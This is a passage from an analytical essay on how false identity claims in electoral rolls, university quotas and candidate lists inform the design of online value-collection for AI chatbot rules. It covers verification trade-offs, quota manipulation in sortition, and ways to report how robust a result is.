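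Since 31 March 2023, voters of Māori descent have been able to change rolls more freely, according to the Electoral Commission's *2023 Media Kit Maori Electoral Option* (2023). Except when local elections are under way, they still can't switch during a by-election in their own electorate, when a few extra voters would help a candidate most.

### Why the results differed

| | What a false claim could gain | Who could see the claim | Who judged it | Abuse found |
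|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | A university place | Officials, later classmates | At first nobody, then university committees | Cases at several universities |
| Oaxaca | The top position on a party's list | Everyone, including rivals | State electoral institute, then a federal court | 15 of 17 declarations |
| Hungary, 1990s | A minority's public office; voters needed no claim | Everyone, for candidates | Nobody | Not measured |
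| Hungary, after 2005 | The same, or a vote in the minority's election | Everyone, for candidates; a few officials, for voters | Mainly the person's own declaration | Not measured |
| Finland | One vote for a body that negotiates over land | Election officials, and courts on appeal | Sámi Parliament, then the courts | 93 disputed voters, sincerity unknown |
| New Zealand | A vote in a different electorate | Electoral officials | The person's own declaration | Not measured |

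The size of the reward plausibly explains part of the pattern. The clearest abuse occurred where one declaration could win a place on a degree course or the leadership of a town council, while a New Zealand voter has almost nothing to gain. Finland fits less well, because nearly 200 people went to court over a vote that is worth little. Some of them wanted recognition, which is worth a great deal to people who believe they are Sámi. If the allegation of organised applications is true, others had help from groups with far more at stake than any individual voter. In Oaxaca, too, the parties submitted the late declarations because they needed them to satisfy the parity rule. An organisation's potential gain may therefore predict abuse better than an individual's.

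Oaxaca's rate of 15 in 17 was so high because very few transgender or muxe people were standing for the top positions, while many men wanted them. Impostors easily outnumbered the few true members, as they did among the supposed kayak owners in Wessling and colleagues' experiment. The rate is not evidence that people who declare themselves transgender usually lie.

Visibility seems to have helped people detect false claims more than it prevented them. The parties in Oaxaca listed well-known local politicians even though the lists were public, and a rival objected within four days. In Brazil, pressure for checks came from Black students and movements, who could see who was taking the reserved places. In both countries, the people who exposed false claims were those who stood to lose from them.

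The effect of penalties is much harder to judge. Expulsion from a Brazilian university is severe, but a few known cases can't show whether the threat of it changed anyone's behaviour. The rule in Oaxaca was so new that nobody knew what would happen to people who broke it. Applicants whom the Sámi Parliament turned down lost nothing they already had, except perhaps their legal costs.

Neither insiders nor outsiders were clearly better at judging identity claims. The Sámi Parliament wrongly left nearly 70 voters off its roll, and a state court wrongly added others. Oaxaca's institute first accepted all 17 candidates and then rejected all 17. A second body helped in Oaxaca because it could correct the institute's mistakes and looked at each candidate's documents instead of treating the candidates as a group.

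These explanations are tentative, because the countries differ in all of these respects at once, and in many others. Abuse is also found only where somebody looks for it. If New Zealand has few false declarations, the low reward is a likely reason. But people can join the roll without proving their ancestry, so false declarations could be common and go unnoticed if nobody checked.

### What carries over to an anonymous online collection

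Most of what exposed false claims in these countries is missing when an AI developer gathers values online. No rival candidate or classmate sees that a participant has ticked "Buddhist". A developer could interview participants by video, much as Brazilian committees see applicants in person, but that would end their anonymity and reveal nothing about their religion. Participants who are caught normally lose no more than a fee or an account.

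Organisations would play almost the same part when AI developers gather values. Like the parties in Oaxaca, a company or campaign that wants to change a chatbot's rules has much more to gain than any of the people declaring an identity. It could pay each participant a little, or write their statements for them. Online, it also wouldn't need well-known politicians, whose past is public.

How closely a collection of values resembles New Zealand or Oaxaca depends on how the organisers weight the answers. If every participant counts equally, people gain as little from a false label as they do from falsely declaring descent in New Zealand. If the organisers give groups equal weight or use a max-min rule, the reward is closer to Oaxaca's, and the apparent lack of manipulation in New Zealand doesn't help predict what would happen.

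The Mexican court compared what people had said before they had a reason to lie with what they said afterwards, which required no proof of gender. A survey platform that keeps its members' earlier answers can make the same comparison, as Wessling and colleagues did with workers on Mechanical Turk. The comparison doesn't work on a new account or on someone who lied from the beginning. It can also wrongly flag people whose identity has really changed, such as a recent convert, which is why the court insisted that a late declaration could still be true.

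Filtering online participants can also harm true members of a group, who have less chance of getting the mistake corrected. The two candidates in Oaxaca and the voters missing from the Sámi roll knew that officials had excluded them, and they could go to court. An online participant whom a filter removes will often get no explanation, and may never learn that the organisers discarded their answers.

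## Choosing how much proof to ask for

Some impostors will get in if organisers check nothing, but demanding strong proof will shut out some real members. Either mistake can distort what a group seems to think. Exclusion is harder to notice because the excluded members leave no answers to inspect.

### Two ways to get a group wrong

Suppose 260 people say they belong to a religious group, and a developer asks them whether its chatbot should be forbidden to record a user's religion. Only 200 of them really belong, and half of those support the rule. The other 60 don't belong, and 90% of them support it, perhaps because they say yes to most things.

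The developer could accept everyone, run a light check, or run a strict one. A light check might use trap questions and compare people's answers with what they said about themselves earlier. Suppose it removes 80% of the false members and, at random, 10% of the genuine ones. A strict check might require a passport and a letter from a congregation. Suppose it lets through only three false members but also only 80 genuine ones, of whom just 35% support the rule. Members who fear exposure want the rule most, and they are also the least willing to send anyone their documents.

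| | No check | Light check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine members left | 200 | 180 | 80 |
| False members left | 60 | 12 | 3 |
| Support among the genuine members left | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Measured support | 59% | 52.5% | 37% |
| Distance from the true 50% | 9 points | 2.5 points | 13 points |

The strict check gives the purest sample, 96% of it genuine, and the least accurate result. The error has two parts:

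$$\text{error}=\varphi\,(s_F-s)+(1-\varphi)(s_R-s)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the false share of the people who remain, and $s$ is the true support among all members. Among those who remain, support is $s_F$ for false members and $s_R$ for genuine ones. Under the strict check, false members add 1.4 points and losing genuine members subtracts 14.5.

If the strict check had removed genuine members at random, it would have measured support at 51%, the best result of the three. It does worse than the light check if support among the genuine members who pass falls below about 46%, and worse than no check if it falls below about 39%. The light check removes 48 false members and 20 genuine ones. The strict check removes only nine more false members, but another 100 genuine ones.

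A real developer would see only the measured figures and could not tell which was closest to the truth. It could learn more by first testing the check on people whose membership nobody disputes, including some who are poor or wary of officials, and counting how many fail.

### Who fails a strict check

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half are children whose births were never registered, so probably fewer than 400 million are adults, but those adults are concentrated in certain places. About 80% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa have identity documents, and in nine countries there the figure is below 70%. In 12 developing economies, men are more likely than women to have identity documents, and the gap reaches 20 percentage points in Niger.

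Asking for a phone number instead would exclude many of the same people, since 41% of adults without identity documents say they can't buy a SIM card. Digital identities are rarer still. About 32% of adults have one in the countries the World Bank surveyed that offer them, ranging from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Turkey. A project that required one could recruit easily in Turkey but would exclude almost all adults in Bolivia.

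India's largest welfare programme shows both errors in practice. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied reforms that introduced stricter, biometric identity requirements. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point. These beneficiaries had much more reason to persist with the checks than someone filling in a survey about chatbots.

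Other people have documents but are afraid to show them. KFF (2025), a health policy organisation, asked immigrants in the United States whether they had avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care because they did not want to draw attention to someone's immigration status. Among those who were probably undocumented, 27% had done so in 2023 and 46% in 2025. In the same group, 78% worried that health providers would pass information to immigration officers. They had some reason to worry, because in June 2025 the government shared non-citizens' Medicaid data with the Department of Homeland Security. A court temporarily blocked this sharing in 20 states.

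People who give up help with food and rent to stay unnoticed are unlikely to send a passport to an AI company for a few dollars. The American broadcaster OPB (2025) reports that people of colour worry more than non-Hispanic white people that the government will share their data or use it against them. Trivellore Raghunathan, a statistician at the University of Michigan, told OPB he feared that one distrustful community might stop answering federal surveys altogether. The figures for that community could then become useless even if the average for the whole population barely changed.

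Refusing to provide proof is also weak evidence of dishonesty, as the Pew Research Center test of voter records showed. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* reports that researchers suspected seven people of lying to get into its British focus groups but decided that unwillingness to appear on camera was not enough on its own to exclude anyone.

### Recruiting so that less proof is needed

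Organisers can avoid part of this dilemma by changing how people get in and what they gain by naming a group.

Random invitation keeps out most people looking for surveys to join. In spring 2026 Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, held an assembly of residents to advise it on using AI. According to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, the non-profit Civic Genius recruited for it by posting 15,000 letters using voter and tax lists. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and carers, to reach people who might have no permanent address. Software then drew a representative sample of 40 people from those who responded, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Of these, 32 came on the first day and 29 finished. Each was paid $500 for about 40 hours. That sum might attract fraudsters, but those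 who never got a letter could not claim it.

However, people who accept such an invitation usually describe themselves, and organisers use those descriptions to fill quotas. Suppose 400 people volunteer for 40 seats, four of which are reserved for a small religious group, and only five volunteers say they belong to it. Each of the five has an 80% chance of a seat, compared with about 9% for everyone else. A sixth volunteer who falsely claims to belong raises their own chance from about 9% to 67%. The quota therefore rewards a false claim, as a large group weight does.

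The selection software can make this worse. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, discuss a rule called Leximin, which raises the lowest chances of selection as far as possible and pays no attention to the highest. A volunteer who guesses which kinds of people are scarce can claim to be one and be certain of a seat. An alternative, Minimax, keeps the highest chance as low as possible. It resists manipulation very well but often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. They propose a compromise, *Goldilocks*, which picks the lottery that minimises

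$$\frac{\max(\pi)}{\text{avg}(\pi)}+\gamma\,\frac{\text{avg}(\pi)}{\min(\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ lists everyone's chances and $\gamma$ sets how much the organisers care about the lowest one. With $c$ liars among $n$ volunteers, no liar's chance can rise by more than roughly $\sqrt c/n$, apart from constants. For nine liars among 400 volunteers, that is under one percentage point.

This guarantee requires many volunteers with every combination of characteristics that occurs in the pool, so it gives little protection to the five volunteers in the example. No other rule could do much better while keeping the quota. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) also measures how many seats a group of liars can expect to take for a group of their choice, which is more useful for judging whether a minority's seats went to that minority. It points out that the original analysis of these manipulations met the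 quotas only on average, not necessarily in each panel.

Community organisations can recruit people they already know. In *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research*, Gray, Higgins and colleagues (2026) expect this to help researchers identify genuine participants, though they don't quantify the benefit. They also describe a study of LGBTQ people whose protocol included members of that population as co-investigators or advisers.

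This works only if the invitation stays within the community. *Therapy without faith* recruited 25 Muslims through mosques, Muslim organisations and social media. It paid only £10, but the researcher still had to screen for impostors, and ignored messages when several people registered within minutes of the advertisement or sent emails in similar formats. An organisation also mainly reaches people who get on with it. A mosque committee would probably miss Muslims who stopped attending after a quarrel, and those people may disagree with its members about how a chatbot should discuss Islam.

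Vouching provides more proof, since each participant personally names others who belong. But it can fail through carelessness. In the interview study *From fishing village to atomic town and present*, one participant, trying to help, shared the invitation on social media, and about 130 emails arrived within three or four days. Some had near-identical wording or gave false affiliations. The emails stopped when the participant took the post down. Single-use personal links would have prevented this, but they can't stop a member who knowingly vouches for impostors. People also tend to vouch for their friends, so the sample may lean towards one circle's opinions.

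The same researchers had already begun asking applicants about local health services, travel and jobs, after an interviewee turned out to know little about the area. Such questions take little effort to ask, and applicants don't have to give their names. But newcomers to the area may fail them, and an AI agent could probably pass many.

Organisers could also stop rewarding people for naming a group. The crudest way is to remove payment, which is expensive. *Digital Deception* reports an experiment in which researchers advertised a survey on social media. With a $15 reward, they got 142 genuine completions in 17 hours, compared with 24 in 60 hours without it. Advertising alone cost about $2.40 per completed survey with the reward and about $58 without it. Gray and colleagues suggest a prize draw as a compromise, although they also quote a researcher who was astonished that impostors had joined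 a study just for a chance of winning.

It makes more sense to keep the payment and give everyone the same amount, whatever group they name. Organisers can do this by settling who is eligible before they ask about identity. For the control group in their experiment, Lynch and colleagues admitted anyone who had ever had a vaccine of any kind, which excluded only five of 325 people. They then asked about flu jabs, when nobody had anything left to gain by lying. Wessling and colleagues' studies without an entry requirement worked the same way.

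The drawback is that organisers can't choose who takes part. To hear from 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, they would have to admit about 1,000 people. At $5 each, that costs $5,000 instead of the $100 it would take to pay only those 20. Respondents also bring habits from other surveys. The Pew Research Center set no demographic quotas in its 2024 survey, yet bogus respondents still tended to claim to be Hispanic. Equal pay also doesn't deter someone who wants to influence the chatbot.

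Caps on group weights reduce what such a person can gain, but only if they are low enough. Pew limits its weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, so no participant counts for more than the person at the 99th. In the earlier example of jokes about religion, this limit would not change group D's weight. Its 20 members were 2% of the participants, so the person at the 99th percentile would be one of them, with the full weight of 12.5.

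A lower cap takes away the protection that organisers wanted to give D. If its members count $w$ times each and the other groups keep their equal weights, *Ask* beats *Tell* only when

$$362.5+10w>425+2w,\qquad\text{so } w>7.8$$

A cap of 5 would more than halve an impostor's influence, but *Tell* would then win even if everyone were honest. Organisers therefore need to set the cap before they see any results, because otherwise they could pick one that makes their preferred option win.

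Finally, organisers can cluster people by their answers, as Collective Constitutional AI did. People then have no label to fake, but the clusters can be unstable, as Gelauff found, and may not match the group the developer wanted to hear from.

### Reporting how easily a result could change

Some doubt about who took part will remain under any of these designs. The simplest way for organisers to show readers how much it matters is to publish each result twice, with and without the answers they flagged as suspicious. Gray and colleagues stress that warning signs, such as a vague email or an unusual preoccupation with payment, are a reason to look further and don't prove fraud. Neither version is therefore the correct one. If both support the same conclusion, readers can worry less about the flags.

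The journal *Nursing Reports* plans to require authors who recruit participants online to report how many impostors they found and whether they excluded them. It found no such requirement in the standard reporting guidelines for health research. Developers who publish value datasets could follow the same rule with almost no extra work.

Organisers can also report how many false members it would take to reverse a finding. Suppose $k$ of $n$ participants support a rule. If $z$ of the supporters turn out to be false and organisers remove them, the majority disappears once

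$$\frac{k-z}{n-z}\le\frac12,\qquad\text{that is, } z\ge 2k-n$$

Without any check, 154 of the 260 people in the opening example supported the rule, so $z$ is 48. The developer could report: "59% support the rule, but there would be no majority if 48 of the 260 participants were false members who supported it." Those 48 are 18% of the participants. In a review of 23 health studies that Gray and colleagues cite, 18 had detected impostors, and the share of fraudulent participants ranged from 3% to 94%, so a majority that depends on fewer than 18% of participants being false is not secure.

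It is just as useful to report how many wrongly excluded people it would take to change the result. After the strict check removed 177 people, about 31 of the remaining 83 supported the rule. If the 177 included 22 genuine supporters and no genuine opponents, putting those supporters back would turn 37% into a majority. Each genuine opponent among the 177 would raise the number of supporters needed by one. Publishing only the 37% would hide how much the result depended on who was excluded.

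The equivalent calculation for rankings and reward models needs a computer, because every comparison affects every score. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for the Bradley–Terry model, which is a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores and is also used to train reward models. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two AI models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores exactly. On Chatbot Arena, removing three in every 100,000 votes (0.003%) changed which model came first.

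Any reversal the method finds is certain because the method recalculates the ranking, but it can miss others. The method took under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. The result means that the top two models were so close that a handful of careless votes could have decided between them, not that anyone cheated. MT-bench, which ranks models using expert judges and carefully written prompts, was notably more robust.

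The method identifies the few votes that the result depends on, so organisers could check only the people who cast them rather than ask 1,000 people for documents. They would need to check influential voters on both sides, because otherwise they would remove only supporters of whichever option was ahead.

In Snohomish County's assembly, a recommendation needed 80% of the vote to pass. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that one against using AI to replace whole departments got 79%. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have passed it. The assembly softened the effect of the cutoff by listing proposals with between 50% and 80% separately, as having "broad support", so the county council could see that the recommendation had only just failed.

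### More at stake, more proof

How much proof is reasonable depends on what a wrong result would do and whether anyone could put it right. No experiment settles where the lines should fall, but the evidence so far suggests something like this:

| Use of the answers | Proof from participants | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A published survey of a group's opinions | Their own statement, with checks for bots and repeat accounts | Results with and without flagged answers |
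| Training data sorted by group | The same, plus a comparison with what they said earlier | A cap on weights, fixed in advance |
| Proposals that staff or officials review | Evidence that each account belongs to a different person | The number of false members that would reverse each result |
| A binding rule for a deployed model | The same, plus a choice of several kinds of evidence of membership from people whose answers could decide the result | Recruitment by two separate routes, and a right of appeal |

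Snohomish County belongs in the third row. The assembly passed 35 recommendations, and the council can still reject any of them, so an impostor would also have had to get a proposal past elected officials. At the far end, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments, which would have a strong interest in who sat in it. Inviting people at random would be the natural defence, but there is no list of all the world's people to draw names from, and the people missing from national registers are often those whom other consultations also miss.

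When the stakes are high, a developer can gain confidence with fairly little extra effort by recruiting people through two separate routes. It could ask the same question of people it invited at random and people recruited by community organisations. Anyone trying to manipulate the results would then have to infiltrate both groups, and members who distrust one route might accept the other. If the results differ, the developer at least knows it shouldn't write the rule yet.

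The table doesn't work when the stakes are high and proof is dangerous, as it would be for gay people in a country that punishes homosexuality. Asking them for evidence could get them arrested, and ignoring them would let everyone else decide the rule. A developer can instead limit the effect of unproven claims. A strong objection from self-declared members could suspend a rule and start a review, without deciding the outcome. Impostors could then delay a rule, but this would be much less harmful than letting them write one.
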